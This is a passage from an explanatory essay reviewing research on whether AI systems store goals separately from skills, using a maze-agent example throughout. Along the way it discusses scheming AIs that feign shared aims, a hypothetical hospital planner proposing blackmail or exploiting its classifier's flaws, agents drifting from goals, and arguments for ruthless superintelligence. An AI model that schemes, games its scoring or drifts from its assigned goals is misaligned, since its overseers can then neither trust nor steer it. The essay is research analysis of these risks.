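Here Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 84%.

More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were more consistent. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of random sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Utilities fitted to larger models' choices also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were closer to the expected values.

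Later work broadly supports the finding for simple choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) again found that coherence rises with capability, using the models' actual choices instead of their stated preferences. But it also cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

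The format of the question also matters. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for numerical judgments about another person's preferences. For example, someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

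Forced choices may also make preferences look more complete than they are. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, choosing between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference, and treating it as a 50–50 preference improved the fit. But an agent with one of Thornley's preferential gaps could answer the same way. To tell the difference, one could raise the offer to $3,100 and see whether GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders.

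A more serious problem is that a model could give consistent answers by drawing on its knowledge of what people value. In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as various politicians, and fitted utilities to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. One network can evidently produce many rankings on request, so a ranking found in its answers isn't necessarily its own objective. The results for behaviour are also weaker than those for pairwise choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

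Mazeika and colleagues also found that linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. In larger models, the probes' predictions matched the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This makes the ranking readable, the second of the four grades of separation, but doesn't show that the models use it to choose. To change a smaller model's preferences, the researchers retrained it on about 10,000 comparisons, which adjusted weights throughout the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether an edit in one place would have worked.

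### Inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied another kind of consistency, namely whether a model that fails repeatedly at a task fails in the same way each time. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 10 has an error of 100 and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same error but an incoherence of 1. A much more accurate model that alternates between 3 and −1 has an error of 5 and an incoherence of 0.8.

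The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers divided attempts at the same science question by length, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

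Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. The models tested all date from 2025, so the trend may not hold for the much stronger ones available now. Hägele and colleagues also caution that their tasks had clear targets. They would expect bias to dominate as a model became more capable if developers trained it on the wrong objective.

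In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers take this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. They measured where the networks ended up but did not look for an objective inside them.

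These results are compatible with the growing consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found, since a model can rank outcomes reliably and still make erratic mistakes on a long task. Erratic mistakes also aren't evidence against a stored objective. If the map agent takes a random step one time in ten, it will fail differently on different attempts, even though its record of the goal square is accurate. A table agent whose entries all lead to the wrong square will fail the same way every time, despite storing no goal.

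## The argument that separating goals from skills costs too much

The bit counts for the maze measured how much an agent has to store, but not how long it takes to run. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that fully separating goals from skills takes so many resources to learn and run that nobody should expect it by default.

The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where developers could build an advanced AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. The argument concerns only orthogonality at runtime. In the maze, someone could build a table agent for any of the 100 squares, so orthogonality in design holds even if no table agent can change its goal.

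Orthogonality at runtime requires extra resources, partly because the agent has to learn and keep information that its present goal doesn't need, in case a later goal does. Suppose each square of the maze also has a coloured floor. An agent that only ever looks for one square can ignore the colours, but an agent that might have to find a red square needs to record all of them. If developers reward a network only for reaching the one square, training does little to make it keep the colours, and editing its goal afterwards won't bring them back. An agent that fully separates its goals from its knowledge also can't use shortcuts that work for only one goal, and has to work out answers that it could have stored.

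Millidge therefore sees full separation as one end of a trade-off curve between flexibility and efficiency, with humans and today's networks somewhere in the middle. The key question is how much efficiency a very capable system would have to give up for a bit more flexibility. Millidge doesn't estimate this, but does connect the trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem gives the argument less support than it seems to, because that average includes problems with no structure at all, whereas different goals in the same maze share the same walls.

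### What a search costs in the maze

Instead of planning afresh each time, a network can use amortisation, storing the results of planning in its learned weights so that it doesn't have to search when it acts. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge explains that this turns a hard problem into one that neural networks are good at, learning to match situations to solutions. Collecting the solutions takes a lot of computation, but each later decision takes little.

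In the maze, the map agent checks up to four moves from each of 100 squares, so it may look up 400 map entries before taking a step, while the table agent looks up one entry. Over a route of 20 moves, a map agent that searches again before every step makes up to 8,000 lookups, compared with 20 for the table agent.

The map agent needs to search only once for each goal and maze. The search numbers every square by its distance from the goal, which is enough to fill in a table of moves. The agent can then follow the table until the goal or the maze changes.

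| Moves before a change | Search before every move | Search once, then follow the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 lookups | 401 lookups |
| 2 | 800 lookups | 402 lookups |
| 20 | 8,000 lookups | 420 lookups |
| 1,000 | 400,000 lookups | 1,400 lookups |

Storing the answer is therefore worthwhile if the agent uses it at least twice. But the stored table works for only one goal, so a map agent that saves effort this way becomes partly a table agent.

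Filling in a table for each of the 100 squares takes up to 40,000 lookups, after which each move towards any of those squares takes only one. Keeping the tables permanently is worthwhile if the same goals recur, but not if most goals are new. The number of possible goals also grows quickly when a goal can include several squares, since there are 970,200 ways to choose three different squares to visit in order. The agent doesn't need a table for each of these, because it can follow the tables for the three squares in turn. But it then needs somewhere to store the list of squares, which is a kind of goal input.

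A changing maze also favours planning. A new wall alters only two of the map's entries but could make any of the 100 tables wrong. If the walls changed every 100 moves and the agent refilled all its tables each time, it would average about 400 lookups per move, as many as an agent that searches before every step.

Searching can take far more computation than this in real problems. Millidge notes that planners struggle when there are many possible actions, when events are partly random, and when the agent can't see everything. An agent that doesn't know which square it is in has to plan for sets of squares it might be in, and there are about 10³⁰ such sets in the maze. Amortisation also has drawbacks. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, but one that relies on stored answers has to learn from millions of games. It may also do badly in positions unlike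 any it has seen.

Many systems combine search with amortisation. AlphaGo, the Go program, uses learned judgments to decide which moves to examine and how good a position is, so it doesn't have to search to the end of the game. Humans seem to rely mostly on habit when a task is familiar and to plan when it is new and important. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a similar hybrid that relies mainly on amortisation, but is highly uncertain about this. Such a hybrid could be hard to redirect even if its search accepts any goal, because its learned judgments may be specific to the goal it was trained on. AlphaGo's learned judgments, like Stockfish's endgame tables, are about winning.

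Commenters on *Orthogonality is expensive* questioned how much its argument implies for safety. Several pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and one said that a very weak form of it is enough to make dangerous AI the default. Another argued that if the goals easiest to give a system are the ones closest to its training, a chatbot should be easy to align with friendly conversation, but an agent trained to win long strategy games should be easy to align with seeking power. One commenter thought that language models have a limited form of orthogonality at runtime, since they can pursue any goal a human would plausibly have. Amortisation over a huge variety of human goals might therefore produce much of the flexibility that the argument says requires many resources.

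### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) use Millidge's argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to the worry that an AI might scheme by pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. One argument for the worry is that training will probably produce a schemer, because far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than would make it sincerely helpful. Belrose and Pope think this argument tacitly assumes that a network has a goal slot, which training could fill with any of those goals.

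They call the assumption behind it goal realism, the view that an agent's goal comes first and explains its behaviour. They favour goal reductionism, which holds that behaviour comes first and that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns in it. On this view, a network learns a collection of context-triggered heuristics, as in Carlsmith's "messy" systems. People may find it convenient to sum these up as a goal, and a sufficiently self-aware AI might do the same.

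Belrose and Pope doubt that training creates goal slots, partly for the empirical reason that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. Their philosophical reason is that an agent's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in at least some possible situation, which suggests that behaviour is more basic than goals.

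The philosophical argument applies equally to both maze agents. Changing the map agent's note of the goal square changes the agent's behaviour, as the argument requires. But the note is still a separate part of the agent, and it explains why the agent goes where it does. So a goal can depend on behaviour in Belrose and Pope's sense and also be stored separately.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection would reward both equally wherever the dots are usually flies. Belrose and Pope think the question has no precise answer, because real representations are always fuzzy. They argue that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a fair account of what training selects for, but it leaves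 open what happens in unlikely situations. If the dots were pellets, for example, a frog that snaps at any black dot would go hungry.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope go on to argue that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any interesting sense. They imagine a hospital system that plans operations in three steps:

1. A language model proposes N plans.
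2. A classifier, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit.
3. The system picks the plan with the lowest score.

The system searches through options and scores them on an explicit objective, so it fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer. But its behavior depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. If one proposal in a million involves blackmailing the hospital's managers, the chance that such a plan appears among 100 proposals is about 0.01%. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier to new evidence that shifts the language model's existing tendencies without replacing them.

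With ten million proposals, a blackmail plan would almost certainly appear, and the classifier would have to rank it against the others. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to rank first, because the classifier learned which simple features distinguished risky plans from safe ones in the past. A plan full of checking and cleaning would show the safe features more strongly than one full of threats. They expect more search to produce plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as one in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. In a footnote, they accept that real internal search is very unlikely to work by sampling random plans and choosing the best, but say that any method that uses an internal score to select among internal computations would behave similarly.

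The hospital example is a good reason not to assume that a system will work cleverly towards whatever its internal score seems to represent. It is weaker evidence against separate parts, because the hospital system is built from them. Someone could replace the lawsuit classifier with one that estimates cost, and the system would start to choose plans that looked cheap. The quality of those plans would depend on what the language model proposed. So the score is easy to replace, but the system reaches grade 4 only for goals that its other parts can serve competently.

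### Wentworth's replies

John Wentworth, whose argument for general-purpose search relies on compression, replied to Belrose and Pope in the comments. He thought their claims about goals were probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, and that most of their arguments weren't strong evidence about either.

Wentworth responded to the point about end-to-end training by saying that evolution also selects whole organisms, yet organisms became very modular. His example shows that training a system as a whole doesn't rule out separate parts. It leaves open when selection produces modules, whether training a neural network will produce them, and whether one of them will hold a goal.

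Wentworth also denied that reductionists about goals must reduce them to behaviour. They could equally reduce a goal to a mechanism inside the system, such as the map agent's note, which has nothing mysterious about it. He agreed that an internal symbol for a goal, like the hospital planner's, may not correspond neatly to anything in the world, but he expected evolution or training to push such symbols towards roughly matching natural features of the world.

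One of the essay's two authors replied that the case for behaviourism is much stronger for AI than for humans, because the equations of common training methods directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. The equations do have this effect, but they achieve it by changing weights, and different weights can produce the same actions. The two maze agents could earn the same reward at every step of training and still act differently when the goal moves.

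Neither side has rigorously defined the structures in dispute. The same author wanted a much stricter definition of "search" and an explanation of why search would make a network simpler, and dismissed many references to internal search as incoherent. Wentworth conceded that nobody understood general-purpose search well enough to define its mechanism, or networks well enough to formalise the compression argument. His own definition was behavioural, and he relied on the argument from recursion to infer an explicit search inside the system.

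They had a similar exchange about modularity. Belrose and Pope's side had looked into the concept and found it too vague to be useful. Wentworth agreed that it had no good formal definition yet, but he didn't think this made it confused or useless. If nobody can say what counts as a module, it is hard to show either that training produces modules or that they are too inefficient.

Wentworth conceded more about existing networks. He was fairly sceptical, though with low confidence, that an internal general-purpose search would shorten the solutions that current architectures learn. He expected most of the danger to come from architectures that differ in important ways. He added that language models can already search "externally" by imitating a person who thinks out loud, although this didn't work very well in 2024.

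### Language models as collections of shallow circuits

An early-2026 post on the forum LessWrong gave a more detailed picture of a capable system without a goal slot. It compared a language model to a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits rather than answers. In this picture, each circuit does a short computation whose output other circuits can use, and the circuits overlap in the same weights. The author had believed in 2019 that AIs as capable as those of early 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly, and wanted to explain why they mostly didn't seem to. To the author, the models appeared to try one strategy after another, and their misbehaviour looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. This was an informal impression, and it may not hold for newer models.

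If the proposal is right, there may be no central objective to find or edit. Developers would instead align a model by strengthening good circuits and weakening bad ones. The proposal's author guessed that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. Theoretical work supports the idea that a network can hold many overlapping circuits. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs networks of width d that emulate sparse logic circuits about d^1.5 wide, so a layer of 10,000 neurons could compute roughly a million logic gates. But *Circuits in Superposition 2* concludes that the circuits must have fewer parameters in total than the network. If each circuit needs 1,000 parameters, a network with a trillion weights has room for fewer than a billion circuits.

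Some evidence also suggests that language models rely on fairly shallow computations. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) traced basic arithmetic in language models to a small set of neurons, each of which recognises a pattern in the numbers and favours certain answers. When a model adds 38 and 45, one neuron might favour answers in the eighties and another might favour answers ending in 3. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on later computations. Layers in the second half of the network mostly refined the current prediction, and the model didn't seem to use more layers for harder problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models trained to produce long chains of reasoning didn't use significantly more of their depth than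 the models they came from.

The most direct evidence on planning comes from *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026), which tested whether models could learn to find paths through graphs in a single pass, without writing anything down or seeing the intermediate steps in training. Tiny transformers learned strategies of up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. Strategies learned at depths of up to five steps worked for up to eight in testing. Newer models may go further, but routes through the ten-by-ten maze can be 99 moves long.

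The main weakness of the shallow-circuits proposal is that a language model can write out its reasoning and build on it in later passes. If a model could do seven rounds of the maze search in each pass and write down the results, it could in principle do 99 rounds in 15 passes, plus however many passes it needed for the writing. Commenters also pointed out that later passes can read some of the internal results of earlier ones, as well as the written words. The proposal's author accepted that written reasoning allows far more sequential computation, but hadn't worked out what this implies, except that it makes alignment harder.

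Written reasoning seems to account for much of what recent models can do. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. This length has taken about twice as long to double as the length of software tasks that models can complete when they can write out their reasoning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Redwood Research attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Models also don't appear to plan their whole argument before they start writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the next eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's reasoning from its activations. Except on tasks with a regular pattern, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time only for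 the next two tokens.

The other objection is that simple parts can form a complex whole. Logic gates are much shallower than any circuit in a language model, but enough of them make a computer that can run any search program. One commenter therefore doubted that aligning each circuit would align the whole. The earlier post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* had suggested that a network might use heuristics to carry out search. The agent with 100 tables does something similar when it chains them to visit three squares in order. Although each table is a habit, whatever picks the next table gives the whole agent a goal that can be replaced.

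Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments that fit parts of both views. The researchers found a small set of activation patterns in Claude models, each linked to a word the model might later say. Only a few dozen are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts from passages about as well as before, which fits the idea that most of the processing is automatic. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

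The patterns also serve many different computations. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern in the same way on four prompts changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. In another test, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern partway through changed the answer from 8 to 6, so Claude was combining at least two steps in one pass. Csordás and colleagues had found no sign of this in Llama. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that a common format is useful because many processes can read a result the model writes once.

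A network can have reason to keep some information separate, possibly including an aim, even if most of its skills are amortised. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it chooses the rhyme word in advance, and replacing that word changes the whole line. But a planned rhyme lasts for only one line. A model could keep short-term aims like this in a shared format while its lasting tendencies, including which aims it adopts, remain spread across many circuits.

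## Views on which separation is partial or depends on the design

The compression argument and the cost argument describe opposing pressures on a network, so training may produce a mixture of planning and habit. The outcome may also depend on what developers build around the network.

### Mixtures of planning and habit

Carlsmith treats the difference between clean and messy systems as a matter of degree, and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can attempt almost any task described to them, and often do a decent job the first time. Carlsmith concludes that humans have some kind of "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", and expects AIs that match humans on diverse tasks to have one too. But much of what people do comes from impulses and rules of thumb. Someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and may be honest out of habit without working out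 whether honesty serves their goals.

Carlsmith thinks that pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about which actions lead to a goal, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favours local heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts might fail in cryptocurrency trading. Every real mind has limited resources and experience, so even somewhat superhuman AIs will probably keep some brittle habits.

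A mixed agent is easy to build in the ten-by-ten maze. Suppose the goal is one of five favourite squares nine times out of ten, and any other square the rest of the time. The agent stores a table of moves for each favourite, and for any other goal it searches its map once and follows the route it finds. A 20-move route takes 20 lookups to a favourite and 420 to another square, so the average is 60, compared with 420 for an agent that searches once for every goal. The mixed agent can reach any square, so it has a working goal slot. But if someone puts up a new wall and corrects the map, the agent will plan around the wall when the goal is another square and may walk into it when the goal is a favourite. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the agent plans or that it follows habits, depending on which goal they tested.

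If goals and skills mix in this way, training can't redirect a system just by slightly changing its goal. Carlsmith thinks it might also have to change the system's heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. Some skills might suffer too. Carlsmith gives the example of an animal-rights advocate whose compassion gets in the way of a job on a factory farm. This makes it less obvious that training could easily turn a helpful model into a schemer. A schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so is useful for now, which may require a cleaner structure than ordinary helpfulness does. But Carlsmith doesn't think messy systems are safe, since humans are messy and some seek power.

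There is a little evidence that greater intelligence doesn't push systems towards a clean separation of goals from knowledge. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by how coherent their behaviour seemed. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and an organisation has more chances to look inconsistent than an insect because it does many more things.

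### Building the separation in

Even if ordinary training never produced a separate planner, developers could build one. Capability pressure would then act on the developers, who would choose architectures with a planner because those worked better.

The game-playing system MuZero is an example. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions:

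- A representation function turns what the agent has observed into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and suggests which actions to try and how much reward to expect.

The researchers wrote MuZero's search procedure by hand. It uses the dynamics function to predict where different sequences of actions lead, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero wasn't given the rules of the board games, but it matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that was. Since MuZero uses the same dynamics function at every simulated step, looking further ahead takes more time but no more weights, unlike in a network with a fixed series of layers.

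MuZero's goals and knowledge are less separate than its division into components suggests. Its dynamics function predicts the reward along with the next hidden state, so there is no separate representation of the goal that could be edited. Training requires the hidden state only to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy, not to describe the environment.

A model that meets this requirement can leave out a lot. Suppose a one-way door in the maze leads into a section of 20 squares with no route to the goal. The model can merge those squares into a single "no more reward" state, leaving 81 states instead of 100, and still predict every reward correctly whatever the agent does. But if the goal moves into that section, the model can't guide the agent to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the range of acceptable models shrinks when a model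 has to work for more policies and more ways of valuing states, until only the true dynamics are left. So a built-in world model may still need varied training before it is useful for new goals.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested MuZero's model in three simple environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions were accurate over a few steps of MuZero's usual behaviour, but became worse over longer sequences and for actions MuZero was unlikely to take. When the researchers made the search treat all actions as equally promising, instead of following the learned policy's suggestions, it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. The learned policy had been keeping the search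 close to situations where the model's predictions were accurate.

Jinke He and colleagues did not change MuZero's goal. But a new goal often calls for unfamiliar actions, where its model is least accurate, so MuZero would probably be hard to redirect despite its separate planner. The result may be specific to the way MuZero's model is trained. They suggest that a model also trained to reconstruct what the agent sees might generalise better.

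A built-in search can also become less important as training goes on. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero benefited from extra thinking time as much as a system with a perfect model did, even when it had about 100 times as much as in training. But in Atari games, MuZero played well when it chose moves from its learned policy alone. The researchers suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search, which would be amortisation in a system built with a planner.

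John Wentworth doubts that current networks gain from an internal search, and he expects most of the danger to come from networks with different designs. If he is right, the absence of a goal slot in a language model would be little evidence about the systems that worry him most.

### Brain-like AI

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that random actions would almost never let an AI found companies or invent new sciences. He thinks only two ways of finding the right actions work in practice. One is imitation, where the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does that. The other is consequentialism, where the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them.

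Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He concludes that either a different kind of AI will become superintelligent and language models never will, or someone will modify language models to rely on consequentialism, which means searching for whatever best achieves an objective. He expects the first. He thinks the resulting AI will be ruthless by default in both cases, because such a search leaves out everything the objective doesn't mention. He expects researchers to keep trying until they build AI that can do original work, because the market for it is enormous.

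The new kind of AI Byrnes expects is "brain-like", meaning that it learns a model of the world, plans with it, and gets its desires from rewards. His earlier post *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) says that this AI's safety properties would have more in common with MuZero's than with a language model's. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts who watches Ahmed learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream, because watching him adds to their knowledge without changing their desires. A language model in its first stage of training, by contrast, turns what it observes directly into behaviour. If people in its training text usually write a certain word in a certain context, the model learns to write that word there. In a later discussion of the 2026 post, Byrnes says that the human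 distinction between beliefs and desires is quite unlike how language models work.

If this is right, whether goals and knowledge separate depends mostly on the kind of AI. Even in a brain-like AI, the separation might be incomplete, because a system that learns from rewards usually stores estimates of how good each situation is. As in a model-free agent, these estimates wouldn't change immediately if the reward changed.

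The weakest part of the case is the claim that there are only two possible answers. When a commenter asked for the argument, Byrnes said that he doesn't expect conventional programming to lead to superintelligence, and that many people would be working on any other promising approach. The two answers could also combine. Another commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could train language models to pursue ambitious goals while keeping a decent character learned from human text. Byrnes replied that a system that kept learning without human input would need some objective to tell good ideas from bad, and that enough training on this objective would erase the decent character.

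It is also unclear how much language models still owe to imitation. Byrnes puts the share at 99%, and illustrates it with a partly made-up example in which a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after learning to predict text and 30% after reinforcement learning. The chance doubles about 164 times in all, and about 156 of those doublings, or 95%, come from learning to predict text. He accepts that the share could fall as reinforcement learning grows. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he says he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can do, though he still thought they struggled with truly novel work. They have since done more original work, so his case now depends more on the claim that they could not build whole new fields of knowledge, one on top of another, with no human input.

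### Plans and goals in text

A language model can write out a plan, check it and revise it. Agent software can have the model attempt a programming task many times, run tests on each attempt and keep one that passes. Much of the planning then happens outside any single pass through the network, and the goal is in the prompt or the tests. Anyone who can edit these can change the goal without changing the model's weights.

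Thane Ruthenis argued that if AI progress came to depend on general-purpose search, people could redirect much of a system's capability through one compact part of it. Rohin Shah agreed that people could redirect near-future systems by changing the prompt or the test, as they already could with any chatbot. But he still doubted that they could retarget a search inside the network, at least for the first transformative AIs. He said that if changing the prompt still worked for superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem.

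In practice, text already redirects capable agents quite well. Liron, who hosted the interview with Byrnes, found that coding agents worked for a while, then stopped and waited for the next instruction. He had expected it to be hard to build an agent that would do a task without trying to optimise everything around it.

The prompt still isn't a goal slot in the full sense, because its contents alone don't determine what the system works towards. In the map agent, only the note of the goal square ranks outcomes. A language model also has tendencies from training, such as refusing certain requests, that affect what it does with any goal it receives. If two models are told to "maximise profit" and only one has learned to avoid fraud, they may pursue different things because their weights differ.

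Other text in the prompt can also compete with the stated goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, in some cases over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted from the original goal to some extent, some much more than others. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents were much better at sticking to a goal. In a stock-trading simulation, they kept trying to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits even under pressure to do something else. But when the researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift.

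That result is hard to explain if the instruction alone sets the goal. But it doesn't show that the agents had a hidden goal of their own, since they may simply have continued the pattern in their history. A better test for a lasting objective would be to change both the instruction and the history, and see whether the agents still favoured the same outcome.

### What each view predicts

These views mostly don't come with experiments attached, but each makes some findings more likely than others.

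| View | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and habit mix | Varied training makes a network easier to redirect, but new goals cost it some skill | Broadly trained networks accept any goal with no loss of skill, or can't pursue new goals at all |
| Separation depends on design | Systems with a built-in model and search have separable parts, while ordinary networks mostly don't | Ordinary networks often develop a search that accepts new goals |
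| Planning happens in text | Changing the prompt redirects the system, and planning gets much worse without written reasoning | Models plan just as well without writing anything down |

More than one of these views could be right. A language model could do most of its planning in text and still have habits that make it better at some goals than others. The views differ most over an ordinary network that has no built-in planner and can't write anything down. If such a network learned to plan for goals it had never trained on, that would show that training can separate goals from knowledge even when designers don't build the separation in.

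## Whether broad competence requires a world model

To plan for a new goal, a network needs information about the effects of its actions, but it is less obvious that every broadly capable agent needs this information. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Richens and colleagues explain that a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that takes one fixed action in every state also meets that condition, so the theorem does not establish the claim in its title that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

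Richens and colleagues' own theorem is more direct. They use "world model" narrowly, to mean an estimate of P, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, with a known limit on the error. Others use the term more broadly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people apply it to anything from simulators to video generators, and that even a policy can be viewed as containing a world model.

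### Measuring a probability from choices

The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. The simplest goals require something to be true now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n combines up to n of these in a fixed order. Goals can also include alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

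The agent doesn't have to be perfect. With a failure rate of δ, its chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80%, an agent with a δ of 0.25 has to succeed at least 60% of the time.

The proof uses either-or goals to turn the agent's choices into measurements. Suppose one square of the maze is slippery, so that moving right from it works only with probability P. The agent can achieve its goal in two ways:

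- Move up first, then try the slippery move ten times and succeed at most k times.
- Move down first, then try the slippery move ten times and succeed more than k times.

The first move commits the agent to one of these. There is no time limit, so the agent can always return to the slippery square for another try, and its chance of success depends only on P. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore moves down when k is 0, 1 or 2, and up when k is 3 or more. An observer who raises k one step at a time sees the switch at 3 and estimates P as 3/10.

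A weaker agent can switch at the wrong point, but not by much. With a δ of 0.5, it may choose the less likely option only if that option is at least half as likely as the other. When k is 1, the chances are 15% for up and 85% for down, so it still has to move down. When k is 4, they are 85% for up and 15% for down, so it has to move up. It must therefore switch when k is 2, 3 or 4.

More tries give a finer estimate. Each try adds two steps to the goal (making the move, then getting the required result), so ten tries need a depth of 21 and fifty need 101. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

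√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for an agent with a δ of 0.5. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.9 at depth 1,001 has the same error bound as a perfect agent at depth 101. If P is 0 or 1, the error is zero, so the observer could recover every wall exactly in a maze without slippery squares.

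Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01 and the agent is perfect at depth 101, the error can be as large as 0.014, which is more than P, so the estimate could leave out a trapdoor that opens once in a hundred visits. Reducing the error to 0.001 would require goals of depth 19,801.

### What kind of competence the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals are about the next step. Suppose two buttons open a door with equal probability. Pressing either one is a perfect choice whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the probability from the agent's choice. With a longer goal, the agent can first signal which result it expects and then press a button, but one step isn't enough to do both.

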